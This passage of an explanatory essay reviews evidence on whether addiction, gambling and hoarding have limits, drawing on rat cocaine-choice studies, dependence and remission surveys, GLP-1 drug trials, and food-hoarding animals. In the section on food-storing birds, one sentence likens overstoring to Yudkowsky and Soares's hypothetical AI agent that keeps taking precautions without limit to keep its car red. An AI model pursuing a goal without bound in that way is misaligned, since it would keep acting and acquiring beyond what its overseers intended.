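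Blocking is the clearest test of Redish's equation. If an animal has learned that a tone predicts food, and the tone and a light then come together before the food, it learns little about the light because the food is not a surprise. If cocaine replaces the food and always produces a positive error, the animal should learn about the light. In 2007, Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this in rats and found that blocking occurred with cocaine, so at least in their experiment, rats could learn to predict cocaine fully.

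Another prediction has better support. Natural rewards stop producing a burst of dopamine once a cue predicts them, but cocaine should continue to produce one, so experienced animals should show two bursts, one after the cue and one after the drug. Phillips and colleagues had already found this in rats that had learned to associate a sound and light with cocaine. This finding supports the idea that cocaine raises dopamine even when the rat expects it, but the blocking result suggests that the rat doesn't learn from that dopamine in the way the equation requires.

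### When there is something else to choose

Both models concern how the drug becomes more attractive with use, but many rats will give it up for sweetened water. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) let 43 rats choose eight times a day between an injection of 0.25 mg of cocaine and 20 seconds of access to water with saccharin. The rats sampled each lever twice before choosing. As a group, they preferred saccharin from the second day, and 94% of animals preferred it overall.

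The researchers then tried to reverse the preference. They raised the dose of cocaine to 1.5 mg, half the dose that causes convulsions, and delayed the saccharin by up to 18 seconds, but the rats still preferred saccharin. Raising the number of presses required from two to eight strengthened the preference, though Redish's model predicts that drug taking should be less sensitive to added effort than other pursuits. Thirst did not explain the preference, since rats preferred cocaine to plain water. Lack of experience with cocaine did not explain it either. Eleven rats had access to cocaine for six hours a day over three weeks, and their intake rose from about 7 mg a day to 26 mg, but after ten days of choosing, none of them preferred cocaine.

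Ahmed, who ran the laboratory, also reports an experiment in which rats could start each choice when they liked. They drank saccharin for a while and then often paused for more than five minutes, apparently because they had had enough. They took no cocaine during these pauses, although it was available throughout. When saccharin wasn't available, the same rats took about ten cocaine injections an hour.

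Monkeys' choice between cocaine and food depends on how much food they are offered. Nader and Woolverton gave monkeys the same choice as Aigner and Balster had, but in three-hour sessions, and varied the dose of cocaine and the number of one-gram food pellets. One monkey chose 0.3 mg of cocaine per kilogram nearly every time when the alternative was one pellet, and at most half the time when it was four. When the alternative was 16 pellets, three of the four monkeys never chose cocaine more than half the time, whatever the dose. Aigner and Balster's monkeys might have eaten more if each choice of food had brought a full meal.

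Venniro and colleagues reported in 2018 that rats chose to spend time with another rat rather than take methamphetamine or heroin, including rats that had scored high on tests for addiction. The preference weakened when the experimenters made the rats wait for company or punished the choice with a shock. A drug may therefore have an advantage over more valuable pursuits because it works quickly and reliably.

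However, of the 184 rats that Ahmed's laboratory tested over five years, 16 (8.7%) preferred cocaine to saccharin. They drank as much sweet water as the others when it was the only thing available, so they didn't dislike it. They continued to choose cocaine even when they were hungry and the alternative was sugar, which would have fed them. In 2004, Deroche-Gamonet and colleagues found a similar minority using three other criteria: pressing when a signal showed that cocaine was unavailable, working hard for a dose, and continuing despite shocks. After about three months of cocaine, 17% of their rats met all three.

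Ahmed concludes that most rats are resilient to addiction and take cocaine because nothing better is available. In his tests, the proportion of rats that preferred cocaine did not rise with the amount they had taken before. This counts against Redish's model, which predicts that each dose makes the drug harder to refuse, and against the idea that enough cocaine would turn any rat into an addict.

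These tests may still understate addiction. According to Oxford University Press' *Psychopharmacology 3e Web Box 12.1*, rats in a later experiment worked harder for cocaine than for saccharin when they were offered one reward at a time and the work required kept increasing. When offered both together, 24 of 29 rats preferred saccharin. In *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* (2010), the same researchers required up to 16 times as much work for saccharin as for cocaine to find the point at which rats would choose either equally often. That measures how much the rats prefer saccharin to cocaine, but not how hard they would find it to live without either.

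The timing of the choices also matters. Lenoir and colleagues left ten minutes between choices so that each dose had time to wear off. In 2016, Vandaele and colleagues found that rats under the influence of cocaine tended to take more of it instead of switching to saccharin. Rats under the influence of heroin, which increases appetite, switched more readily. Ahmed had reason to space the choices, since cocaine can interfere with drinking and make the sweet water seem worse than it is. But an animal in the middle of a binge chooses while the drug is acting, so spacing the choices leaves out part of the problem.

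The results may also not carry over to people who smoke crack. In one experiment described by Oxford University Press, regular users almost always chose 25 or 50 mg of smoked cocaine over a $5 voucher. They might still have chosen something better over the cocaine, since $5, like one pellet, is a small alternative. But the experiment does show that rats' preference for sweet water is weak evidence that heavy users place a low value on cocaine.

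### A rising target with a ceiling

Cocaine satiates rats, at least for a few minutes. They wait when their drug level is high and inject less often when the dose is larger, so cocaine taking doesn't pass the first test the way brain stimulation does. The deaths with unlimited access are consistent with this, because cocaine takes several seconds to act and a rat that injects rapidly can overshoot its setpoint before it feels the earlier doses. However, the erratic intake of Bozarth and Wise's rats suggests that regulation works less well when access is unlimited.

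Escalation comes much closer to passing the second test, which asks for a target that rises as the animal reaches it. In the model by Keramati and colleagues, every injection raises the setpoint, whereas palatable food shifts it only once. But they also give the setpoint a maximum, because biological variables can't be infinite. In the table above, the rat with six hours of access a day would reach a maximum of 200 in three weeks and then take a large but steady amount. Cocaine therefore passes the second test only until the setpoint reaches its maximum. It is not yet known how high the maximum is in a real rat, or whether the rat can reach it before the drug kills it.

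The other two tests are easier. Rats want cocaine for its immediate effect and don't stockpile it, so cocaine is not an unlimited means to a limited end for them. They also don't want as much as they can get, because too large a dose takes them past the level they are trying to hold. An animal can prefer a drug to everything else and still want only a fixed amount of it per hour, so Redish's growing values need not be an exception.

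Cocaine displaces other needs to different degrees, depending on the alternative and the animal. Aigner and Balster's monkeys neglected food that was available four times an hour, while most of Lenoir's rats chose calorie-free sweetened water over cocaine. In Ahmed's work, the 16 rats that preferred cocaine kept choosing it over sugar even when they were hungry.

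## Addiction in people

Ahmed's rats mostly gave up cocaine when they could have something sweet instead. If his conclusion applies to people, who usually have far more to choose from than a caged rat, most people who try a drug should never become addicted, and many who do should eventually stop. Surveys support both predictions, except that most smokers become dependent.

### How many become dependent and how many stop

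The best-known figures come from a US survey of about 43,000 adults in 2001 and 2002. Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues used it in 2011 to estimate how many users of each drug become dependent at some point. Users count as dependent if they meet psychiatric criteria such as failing to cut down or giving up other activities for the drug. In *Addiction and Choice*, the psychologist Gene Heyman (2013) fitted curves to their data on remission, which means going at least a year without meeting these criteria.

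| Drug | Users who become dependent | Time until half have remitted | Remitting each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine | 21% | 4 years | 16% |
| Cannabis | 9% | 6 years | 11% |
| Alcohol | 23% | 16 years | 4% |

The last column follows from the one before it because Heyman found that roughly the same share of people who were still dependent went into remission each year. Nicotine users are more likely to become dependent and take longer to stop. About 68% become dependent, and it takes around 26 years for half of them to stop.

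Other surveys give different figures. An older one, described in *Epidemiologic Analysis of Alcohol and Tobacco Use*, put dependence at about 15% of drinkers and 32% of tobacco users. *Challenging the “Inoffensiveness” of Regular Cannabis Use* puts it at one in six or seven cannabis users. No single percentage is very reliable, but none of these surveys found that most people who drink or use cannabis become dependent.

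Some people recover from alcohol dependence without abstaining. *Recovery From DSM–IV Alcohol Dependence* (Dawson, Grant and colleagues, 2006) looked at 4,422 adults who had been dependent on alcohol more than a year earlier. A quarter were still dependent, 27% still had some symptoms, 18% had stopped drinking, and about 30% were drinking without symptoms. The last group suggests that dependence doesn't always permanently remove the limit on drinking. In a Canadian sample, *Is Recovery from Cannabis Dependence Possible?* found that 72% of people with past cannabis dependence were in remission, though only 53% were free of all addictions and mental illness.

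Most American soldiers who became addicted to heroin in Vietnam recovered after they came home. *Beyond America's War on Drugs* recounts that Lee Robins surveyed troops in 1971, when many people feared they would bring heroin addiction home, and found that 45% had used opium or heroin in Vietnam. About 20% had been addicted. Robins later reported that only 5% of the addicted men became addicted again within ten months of returning, and 12% within three years. About half of them tried heroin again at home, so they could still get it. But most had been in Vietnam for only about a year, so their recovery may not be typical of people who have used heroin for ten years.

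### Who is missing from the samples

Doctors tend to see much worse outcomes. Heyman points out that until the mid-1970s, almost all addiction research was on people who had been in treatment, often in prison hospitals. In some studies, nearly all the participants were men with long arrest records and poor work histories, and such people are less likely to quit. In the 2001–2002 survey, only 16% of currently dependent people were in any kind of treatment, including self-help groups.

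Even a clinic that chose its patients at random from people who are currently addicted would see a disproportionate number of long cases. Suppose 100 people become addicted each year, 80 of them for two years and 20 for twenty years. At any given time there would be 160 short cases and 400 long ones. About 71% of the clinic's patients would therefore have the long form, although 80% of the people who become addicted recover after two years.

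Household surveys are biased in the other direction because they miss people who are in prison, homeless or dead. Yih-Ing Hser and colleagues traced 581 men 33 years after they had entered a compulsory treatment programme for heroin addiction in California, and 284 had died. Heyman replies that there are probably too few missing and dead people to change the trends much. This is plausible for the drugs in the table, but the table doesn't include heroin.

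The survey also includes a group that recovers slowly. If 16% of people dependent on cocaine remitted every year, only about 1% would still be dependent after 25 years. Heyman reports that about 5% are still dependent well into their 40s, roughly 25 years after the typical start at age 20. Clinicians who call addiction a chronic, relapsing condition may be describing these people accurately.

### Disease or choice

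Alan Leshner, Nora Volkow and George Koob, who have all led US government institutes on addiction, regard addiction as a chronic brain disease. In their view, repeated drug use dulls the response to ordinary rewards, makes cues for the drug more powerful, and produces distress when the drug wears off. It also weakens the prefrontal regions that would otherwise restrain the urge, so a person can sincerely want to stop and still keep using.

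Heyman accepts that drugs change the brain and that addiction is partly heritable, but denies that either fact makes drug use compulsive, since religious and political beliefs are partly heritable too. People mostly quit for reasons that affect other decisions, such as money, fear of the law, and wanting their children's respect. The remission rate also hardly changes with the length of dependence, though it should fall if each year of use made quitting harder.

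The slow group weakens that last argument. Heyman also wrote that no study had shown a drug-induced brain change to cause compulsive use. Pascoli's laboratory has since come close to showing this by turning compulsive pressing on and off in mice through a single brain connection, although the mice were working for light, not a drug. Defenders of the disease view, including Markus Heilig and colleagues in a 2021 review, add that people recover from many diseases without treatment. Remission alone can't settle whether to call addiction a disease, but it is strong evidence against the stronger claim that addicted people can't respond to consequences.

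Heyman explains why people choose something so harmful for years partly through melioration, which means always taking whichever option is better at the moment, even when each choice makes later options worse. Suppose that, for someone who doesn't use the drug, a day on it would be worth 10 and a sober day is worth 8. Daily use lowers both values by 8, to 2 and 0. The drug is still better by 2 every day, so a person who decides one day at a time ends up with 2 a day instead of 8.

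Another part is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value steeply over the first short delay and more slowly after that. One common formula divides the reward by one plus the delay in days. Tonight, a drink worth 10 beats a clear head worth 15 tomorrow, because the one-day delay halves the clear head's value to 7.5. A week in advance, the drink is worth 1.25 and the clear head 1.67, so the same person plans to stay sober. This would explain why people throw away their cigarettes and buy more the next day, even if their desire for cigarettes has a limit.

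If drug use responds to incentives, paying people to abstain should work. Stephen Higgins and colleagues tested this in 1994 with 40 adults dependent on cocaine. All of them received 24 weeks of counselling, and for the first 12 weeks half could also earn vouchers for urine samples free of cocaine. The first clean sample earned $2.50 and each further one $1.25 more than the last, with a $10 bonus for every three in a row. A positive sample reset the payment to $2.50. Someone whose samples were all clean could earn $997.50 in goods. In the voucher group, 75% completed treatment, compared with 40% of the others. The longest run of abstinence averaged 11.7 weeks in the voucher group and 6.0 weeks in the other group.

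These people were clearly addicted, yet modest voucher payments nearly doubled how long they abstained from cocaine. The vouchers were also quick and certain, unlike most rewards of sobriety. But the average person in the voucher group still abstained for less than half the treatment period.

### Gambling

Gambling shows how far learning can go without a drug. It neither depletes nor restores any substance in the body, yet in 2013 psychiatrists moved gambling disorder into the same chapter of their diagnostic manual as drug addiction. According to a 2024 review by Tran and colleagues in *The Lancet Public Health*, about 46% of adults worldwide had gambled in the past year, and 1.4% (about 3% of gamblers) had gambled problematically. About 16% of people who used online casinos or slot machines had gambled problematically. Recovery is common here too. In two US surveys, Wendy Slutske found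 that more than a third of people who had ever been pathological gamblers had had no gambling problems in the past year, though only about a tenth had ever sought treatment.

Slot machines pay out after an unpredictable number of plays. Animals rewarded this way respond quickly and persist for a long time after the rewards stop, partly because they have already experienced long runs without a reward. If one play in ten wins, a player will lose the next 20 plays about 12% of the time, even when the machine is working normally.

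Unpredictability alone doesn't explain why people keep playing at a loss. Suppose a machine costs $1.10 a play and pays $10 one time in ten. In the kind of learning that Redish started from, the value of a play settles at $1. A win is $9 better than expected and a loss is $1 worse, but losses are nine times as common, so the errors cancel. The player should learn that the machine isn't worth $1.10. But if the player learned only half as much from losses as from wins, the value would settle at about $1.82, and playing would seem well worth the price.

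Some evidence supports a bias of this kind. Luke Clark and colleagues found in 2009 that near misses, a type of loss, felt unpleasant but increased people's desire to continue when they had chosen the gamble themselves. Michael Frank and colleagues found in 2004 that patients with Parkinson's disease learned better from good outcomes than from bad ones while on dopamine medication, and the reverse when off it.

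Such medication can also cause people to start gambling. Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, and drugs called dopamine agonists compensate by acting directly on dopamine receptors. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues studied 3,090 patients in 2010 and found that 5% had a gambling problem. About 17% of those taking an agonist had a problem with gambling, sex, shopping or binge eating, compared with 7% of those not taking one. Mamikonyan and colleagues published a smaller follow-up study in 2008, in which ten of twelve patients who stopped or substantially reduced their agonist no longer had the problem.

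The drug made an existing pursuit, such as gambling, much more attractive, even though the patients' circumstances may not have changed and the casino paid no better than before. Stopping the drug usually reversed the effect. Most patients on dopamine agonists never developed these problems, so the effect must also depend on something else about the person.

Gamblers often chase their losses, betting more to get even. A person who starts with a $10 bet and doubles it after every loss is down $1,270 after seven straight losses, and must then bet $1,280 to come out $10 ahead. The goal of getting even stays the same, but each failure to reach it raises the stake. The response to a regulated drive such as hunger usually reduces the deficit, whereas chasing losses increases it on average.

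### A shared brake on eating and drinking

GLP-1 drugs, which strengthen the signal to stop eating, also seem to reduce drinking. *GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists for Treating Alcohol Use Disorder* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the trials published by this spring. Results from two more trials came out in July. The table gives the highest dose used in each trial.

| Drug | People | Weeks | Effect on drinking |
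|---|---|---|---|
| Exenatide, 2 mg weekly | 127 | 26 | No overall effect on heavy drinking days |
| Dulaglutide, 1.5 mg weekly | 255 | 12 | Down 29%, significantly more than on placebo |
| Semaglutide, 1 mg weekly | 48 | 9 | Less craving and fewer drinks per drinking day |
| Semaglutide, 2.4 mg weekly | 108 | 26 | Heavy drinking days down 41.1 percentage points, against 26.4 on placebo |
| Oral semaglutide, 7 mg daily | 50 | 8 | Fewer heavy drinking days |
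| Pemvidutide, 2.4 mg weekly | About 100 | 24 | 4.2 fewer heavy drinking days a week, against 2.75 on placebo |

*Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder* (Klausen, Justesen and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest published evidence. The patients all had obesity, wanted treatment, and received cognitive behavioural therapy. They started with about 17 heavy drinking days in 30. By the end, the semaglutide group had about 5 and the placebo group about 9. A blood marker of alcohol fell only in the semaglutide group, which suggests that some of the improvement the placebo group reported wasn't real. However, patients may have guessed which treatment they were getting, and five people left the placebo group because they had obtained semaglutide elsewhere.

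Alcohol contains calories, so semaglutide may reduce drinking by reducing appetite rather than by dampening reward in general. The semaglutide group had been drinking about 72 g of alcohol a day, or about 500 kcal, and those who lost more weight also cut their heavy drinking more. But in the oral trial, drinking fell without weight loss, according to epocrates, a reference service for doctors, which is some evidence against the appetite explanation. In male mice, semaglutide also reduces the rise in dopamine that alcohol produces. However, the oral trial's main measure, craving in the laboratory after holding and smelling a drink, didn't differ from placebo, according to Psychiatric News Alert's *Oral Semaglutide Shows Promise for Reducing Alcohol Consumption* (2026).

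Addictive drugs without calories would be a better test, and results so far are mixed. Dulaglutide had no effect on smoking, and neither did semaglutide among the 31 smokers in Klausen's trial. In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, however, Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025) found that smokers given low-dose semaglutide cut down on cigarettes. Cannabis use fell in the oral trial, but only 11 participants used cannabis. Woo and colleagues also describe a genetic study in which variants that mimic the action of GLP-1 drugs were associated with less problem drinking but had largely no effect on tobacco, cannabis or opioid problems. *GLP‐1 at the Metabolic–Cognitive Interface* lists ongoing trials for other addictive drugs.

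The body's own GLP-1 also doesn't seem to restrain drinking much. Some diabetes drugs slow its breakdown, but Woo and colleagues report that these drugs have no effect on alcohol intake in rodents or US veterans. The weekly injections have a much stronger effect than the GLP-1 released after a meal, and may restrain drinking in a way the body ordinarily does not.

### Addiction on the four tests

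Most drugs satiate their users for a while. Smokers given weaker cigarettes inhale more deeply to get their usual nicotine, much as rats inject more often when each dose is smaller. Gambling is a better candidate for a reward that doesn't satiate. In *Addiction by Design* (2012), the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll describes slot machine players who mainly want to stay absorbed in the game and value a win because it lets them play longer. They often stop only when their money runs out. Nobody has given them free credit to see whether they would stop, as in Olds's 48-hour test.

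Tolerance raises the target for many drug users, as escalation does in rats, but the body limits how high it can go. The diagnostic manual also lists needing to bet more and more for the same excitement as a sign of gambling disorder. The body doesn't limit the size of a bet, so gambling could pass the second test, which drugs fail, though a list of symptoms can't show that bets would keep rising. Loss chasing doesn't count as a rising target, because the gambler bets more in response to losing. It fits the third test better, because the gambler has a limited goal, getting even, but pursues it with open-ended betting.

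Drug users don't usually want an unlimited quantity of the drug. Gamblers may well want unlimited winnings, but that is because winnings are money, which people who never gamble may also want without limit.

Addiction does most of its damage by displacing other parts of a person's life, and the criteria for dependence largely measure this displacement, along with failed attempts to stop. Someone can meet the criteria on a steady daily dose, or not yet meet them despite rising intake. The remission figures therefore show that most dependent people eventually stop letting a drug crowd out the rest of their lives, as many of Dawson's recovered drinkers did while still drinking.

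## Food hoarding in animals and object hoarding in people

Stored things can pile up long after their owner has had enough to eat, whereas a meal has to fit in the stomach and a drug wears off. Clark's nutcracker, a relative of the crow, may bury 30,000 pine seeds in one autumn, and some people fill their homes until they can no longer reach the bed. Researchers have found something that stops hoarding in several animals, although both the animal and human behavior can look limitless. What stops it differs between species.

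### Rats that hoard when they are thin

Fantino and Cabanac reported in 1980 that rats with limited access to food carry more of it home the further their weight has fallen. If we plot the amount hoarded against body weight and extend the line to zero hoarding, we get the weight at which the rat would stop hoarding, which researchers treat as an estimate of its setpoint.

Cabanac and Gosselin (1996), in *Ponderostat*, tested whether hoarding also tracks body fat. They let three rats hoard every other day at various body weights. After each session they anaesthetised the rat and estimated its fat from the electrical conductivity of its body. The less fat a rat had, the more it hoarded. We would expect this pattern if fat were the signal, but the experiment can't prove that it is, because it used only three rats and underfed animals lose fat and weight together.

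The distance to food affects how much rats hoard, but not the weight at which they stop hoarding. In *Rats eating and hoarding as a function of body weight and cost*, rats had two hours a day to leave a warm shelter and fetch food placed 1, 4 or 16 metres away in an alley at −15°C. They ate the same amount regardless of their weight or the distance, but they hoarded more as they got thinner and less when the food was further away. Suppose a rat has a setpoint of 400 g, and for each gram below that weight it hoards 5 g of food when the food is near and 2 g when it is far. At 360 g, it hoards 200 g of food when the food is near and 80 g when it is far, but at 400 g it hoards nothing at either distance.

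An obese rat can still weigh less than its setpoint. Gosselin and Cabanac (1996), in *Ever Higher*, followed six genetically obese rats and six lean ones from 8 to 24 weeks of age. The setpoint they inferred from hoarding rose as the rats grew, reaching 758 g in the obese group and 467 g in the lean group. The rats weighed 729 g and 452 g, so both groups were slightly below their inferred setpoints.

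Weight explains much less of the difference in hoarding between animals. *An effort toward molecular biology of food deprivation induced food hoarding* found no significant relationship between body weight and hoarding in food-deprived mice. Three groups of similar weight stored averages of about 37 g, 12 g and 1 g. This is consistent with the rat results, which compare the same animal at different weights. Each animal can hoard more as it gets thinner, even if some always hoard much more than others.

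A setpoint for fat also doesn't directly limit the size of the hoard, because stored food doesn't affect a rat's weight until the rat eats it. A rat that kept losing its hoard to a neighbour or an experimenter would stay thin and might go on hoarding indefinitely.

### Hamsters that store instead of eating

After a fast, Siberian hamsters hoard much more but hardly eat more. In *Diet self-selection and food hoarding after food deprivation by Siberian hamsters* (1999), Day, Mintz and Bartness deprived hamsters of food for 32 or 56 hours, then offered them sunflower seeds, ordinary pellets and rabbit food. Hoarding rose most on the first day of refeeding, and most of the extra food hoarded was sunflower seeds, which the hamsters already preferred.

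The hormones involved in food hoarding are largely those that control eating. *Neuroendocrine regulation of appetitive ingestive behavior* (Keen-Rhinehart, Ondek and Schneider, 2013) describes how a fast raises ghrelin, which stimulates neurons in the hypothalamus that release two appetite-promoting substances, neuropeptide Y and AgRP. When researchers gave well-fed hamsters as much ghrelin as a 48-hour fast would produce, the animals ate slightly more at first, then hoarded far more for a long time. Injecting either neuropeptide Y or AgRP into the brain also increased hoarding much more than eating. Leptin, a hormone released by fat, reduced the hoarding that followed a fast or a dose of ghrelin. Blocking ghrelin weakened the response to a fast but didn't abolish it, so something else must contribute.

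Eating and hoarding use partly different circuits. Neuropeptide Y promotes eating through one type of receptor and hoarding through another. When researchers damaged the arcuate nucleus, neuropeptide Y had less effect on eating but just as much on hoarding. Hamsters injected with neuropeptide Y and AgRP together ate more within an hour but didn't hoard more until at least four hours after the injection. A hamster can therefore finish eating and still be strongly motivated to collect food.

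How much an animal hoards seems to depend on the food in its burrow as well as the fat on its body. In *Food hoarding behaviour in the golden hamster (Mesocricetus auratus)*, Phillips, Robinson and Davey gave hamsters access to food for a limited time each day. The hamsters didn't eat bigger meals, but they took more food away. Those that could keep their hoards weighed about as much as hamsters with unlimited food, while those that lost their hoards became thin quickly. In a second experiment, the researchers emptied or refilled the hoards. This affected how much the hamsters stored, even without a significant change in body weight. A full store may therefore reduce hoarding directly, at least in golden hamsters.

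Hoarding also subsides once food becomes reliable. *RFamide-related Peptide-3 and the Trade-off between Reproductive and Ingestive Behavior* reports that female golden hamsters hoarded more and more over 12 days of restricted food, and that their hoarding declined over the eight days after food became freely available again. Keen-Rhinehart, Dailey and Bartness (2010), in *Physiological mechanisms for food-hoarding motivation in animals*, suggest that hoarding depends on whether an animal is gaining or losing energy. On this view, a thin hamster that is gaining weight should hoard less than an equally thin one that is still losing it. If hoarding depended only on how far body fat was below a setpoint, the two should hoard the same amount.

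Collecting food may also be rewarding in itself. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2011), in *Increased Feeding and Food Hoarding following Food Deprivation Are Associated with Activation*, found that Brandt's voles ate more than usual after a two-day fast, but when they could hoard, they hoarded more instead of eating more. The fast also activated dopamine neurons. According to Keen-Rhinehart and colleagues' 2013 review, the act of hoarding activates dopamine neurons in gerbils' ventral tegmental area, the region where Pascoli's mice received light stimulation.

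### Birds that lose interest in one food at a time

Scrub jays hide food in many small caches, and what they have just eaten affects what they hide. In *Motivational control of caching behaviour in the scrub jay, Aphelocoma coerulescens*, Clayton and Dickinson (1999) fed jays a powdered food that they could eat but not cache, then gave them whole food to hide. The jays cached less of the whole food only if it was the same kind they had just eaten. For example, a jay full of peanuts hides fewer peanuts but still hides dog kibble. In this respect caching depends on the present value of each food, just as Conover and Shizgal's rats lost interest in sugar but not in the current.

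But jays will also cache stones. In another of Clayton and Dickinson's experiments, jays cached fewer items if they had already cached some, and the drop was largest when the items were the same as before. Eating can't explain why a jay loses interest in hiding stones. Clayton and Dickinson concluded that caching is linked to hunger but also has its own motivational system, which can be satiated.

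This second system is hard to suppress. In *The control of food-caching behavior by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)*, de Kort, Correia and colleagues (2007) report that jays with no choice of where to cache kept caching even though they never got any of the food back. When the jays had two sites and could recover food from only one, they quickly learned to use that one. The consequences of caching changed where the jays put their food more readily than whether they cached.

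Jays can also take later needs into account. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* describes earlier experiments in which jays cached more food in places where they would find none later. In 2007 Correia, Dickinson and Clayton reported that scrub jays learned to cache a food they were tired of if they would want it when they came back. Being full of peanuts therefore does less to stop a jay from caching them if it expects to be hungry for peanuts later.

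Coal tits come closer to hoarding automatically, because they tend to hide the nuts they pick up and don't finish, even bitter ones. O'Hagan, Donley and colleagues (2025), in *Responses of coal tits (Periparus ater) to aversive food*, gave the birds small pieces of peanut soaked in either water or bitter quinine. The tits ate 71% of the plain pieces they picked up and only 22% of the bitter ones. They hoarded 45% of the bitter pieces, although better nuts were available. Of the pieces they didn't finish, they hoarded about the same share of each kind. With larger pieces, they hoarded somewhat more of the plain nuts but still hid over half of the bitter ones. When three birds learned to recognise the bitter nuts by colour, they stopped picking them up.

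O'Hagan and colleagues suggest that a coal tit's motivation to hoard is always high and that hunger sometimes overrides it. In autumn a bird is soon full, so it hides most of what it finds. In winter it is usually hungry and eats the food instead. They predict that tits given plenty of food in late winter would hoard intensely again, though they haven't tested this. The hormonal explanation for hamsters' hoarding doesn't fit coal tits. In an earlier experiment, ghrelin reduced both eating and hoarding in the birds, the opposite of its effect in hamsters.

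### Twice as many seeds as a winter requires

Clark's nutcrackers store far more seeds than one bird needs. They carry the seeds in a pouch under the tongue and bury them a few at a time. For *Foraging of Clark's Nutcrackers on Rapidly Changing Pine Seed Resources*, Vander Wall (1988) watched the birds in the mountains of Utah and estimated that in 1980 each one made 598 trips and buried about 17,900 piñon pine seeds. The estimate assumes that a bird spent half of each day collecting, which is probably too low for the peak of the season. Vander Wall also assumed that a bird can use 90% of the energy in a seed and needs 49,484 kJ to get from mid-October to mid-April.

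| | 1978 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy in the stored seeds | 97,700 kJ | 141,400 kJ |
| Energy the bird can use | 87,930 kJ | 127,260 kJ |
| Surplus over winter needs | 38,446 kJ | 77,776 kJ |
| Usable energy as a multiple of need | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Share the bird could lose and still have enough | 44% | 61% |

Rodents may take much of this surplus before the bird can eat it. *How Nutcrackers Find Their Seed Stores* (Tomback, 1980) cites reports that rodents took 20% of the caches that Eurasian nutcrackers, a related species, had hidden in forest, and 74% of those in tundra. If a Utah bird lost 74% of its 1980 store, it would have 33,088 kJ left, about two thirds of what it needed. Tomback also buried 20 artificial caches in California in March and dug them up three months later. Rodents had emptied 17 of them and taken 92.5% of the seeds. Real losses may be lower, because nutcrackers often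 hide seeds where deep snow protects them.

The birds also keep using their stores after mid-April, to breed early and to feed their young into the summer. Even so, in *Dispersal of whitebark pine seeds by Clark's nutcracker*, Tomback (1982) estimates that one bird stores three to five times the energy it needs, and that in some years the whole population probably stores too much.

Little evidence suggests that nutcrackers stop storing seeds because they have enough. Vander Wall estimated that their trips rose to 13 a day in late September and fell as the cones emptied. The birds stopped storing when hardly any seeds were left to collect.

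In cage experiments, honeybees stored more food when they had more empty comb, and bees that researchers moved from a little empty comb to a lot stored more than bees that had not been short of it. Beekeepers use this by adding boxes of empty comb to a hive. In the wild, a colony has to make its comb from wax, which takes a lot of sugar to produce, and this limits the size of the store. Bumblebees seem to respond to how much food they have already stored. *Divergent Rules for Pollen and Nectar Foraging Bumblebees* cites evidence that their colonies recruit fewer nectar foragers once more than 5% of the visible honeypots are full.

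### Why the average need is not enough

It can be best for an animal to store more food than it will probably use, because gathering an unused seed wastes a little work, while running out of food may kill the animal. Suppose a bird needs 60, 100 or 140 units of food to survive, depending on how hard the winter is, and each kind of winter is equally likely. Thieves and mould together destroy either nothing or half of the store, with equal probability, which gives six equally likely combinations.

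| Units stored | Chance of surviving the winter |
|---|---|
| 100 | 33% |
| 140 | 67% |
| 200 | 83% |
| 280 | 100% |

A bird that stores exactly the average need starves in two winters out of three. To be sure of surviving, it has to store 280 units, and on average 110 of them will be left over in spring. An observer who compared the store with what the bird ate would conclude that it had stored far too much.

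The bird should still stop at 280 units. The last 80 raise its chance of surviving by one in six, which is worth the work unless collecting them is very dangerous, but any more would add nothing. This depends on there being a worst case. If thieves might take 90% of the store, or 99%, each extra seed makes the bird slightly safer, and only the effort of collecting gives it a reason to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares's agent has the same problem when it keeps taking precautions to make sure its car stays red.

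A real animal doesn't have to calculate any of this. If the seeds are always gone by November, a bird that stores for as long as it can will do well, and there is little selection pressure for it to evolve a sense of having enough. Speakman argues that fat is different because too much of it makes an animal easier to catch. Buried seeds don't slow a bird down, so it can store far more food as seeds than as fat.

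### People who cannot throw things away

Psychiatrists made hoarding disorder a separate diagnosis in 2013. People with the disorder have lasting difficulty parting with possessions, regardless of their value, and the clutter makes their living space unusable. Most also buy or collect too much, but the diagnosis doesn't require this.

Postlethwaite, Kellett and Mataix-Cols pooled 11 studies in 2019 and estimated that about 2.5% of people have hoarding disorder. It usually begins in adolescence, causes serious trouble by a person's thirties, and rarely goes away without help. Danielle Cath and colleagues reported in 2017 that, among more than 15,000 people in the Netherlands, the disorder became about 20% more common with every five years of age. They attributed the rise mainly to a growing difficulty with discarding things. Cognitive behavioural therapy helps, but a 2015 meta-analysis by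 David Tolin and colleagues found that most patients still had substantial symptoms after treatment.

A person who has trouble discarding things can fill a house even if they acquire things at an ordinary rate and their desire for new things never increases. Suppose somebody brings home five objects a week and throws out 1% of what they own each week. Their possessions level off at 500, when they are also throwing out five a week. If they throw out only 0.1%, the level is 5,000, and it takes decades to get near it. If they throw out nothing, they have 7,800 more objects after thirty years. This works like the settling-point account of body weight, except that a person who throws nothing out never reaches a settling point.

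Object hoarding doesn't look much like a response to a shortage of food or goods. If people hoarded as rats do, those with hoarding disorder should be thin, but in a 2008 survey by Tolin and colleagues, they were considerably more likely to be overweight than surveyed family members of hoarders. Landau and colleagues found in 2011 that hoarding was associated with stressful events but not with having gone without material things, so people who hoard don't seem to be making up for poverty.

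### Collecting after brain damage

Some people start to hoard after a brain injury. In *A neural basis for collecting behaviour in humans*, Anderson, Damasio and Damasio (2005) studied 86 people with damage to particular parts of the brain and asked a close relative of each about the person's collecting. Thirteen had accumulated so many useless objects that it disrupted their lives, and all 13 had damage to the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Anderson and colleagues concluded that deeper, older parts of the brain produce an urge to acquire, which this region normally restrains and adjusts to the circumstances.

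The dopamine findings in voles and gerbils fit the idea that deeper structures help drive hoarding, but the animal evidence fits less well with the idea that frontal regions restrain it. In 1991, De Brabander and colleagues found that damage to the medial prefrontal cortex made adult rats hoard less food. The rat region may not match the human one, and the damage could have disrupted the planning rats need to carry food pellets home. Still, the result makes it harder to argue that the human injuries simply released an instinct that people share with rodents.

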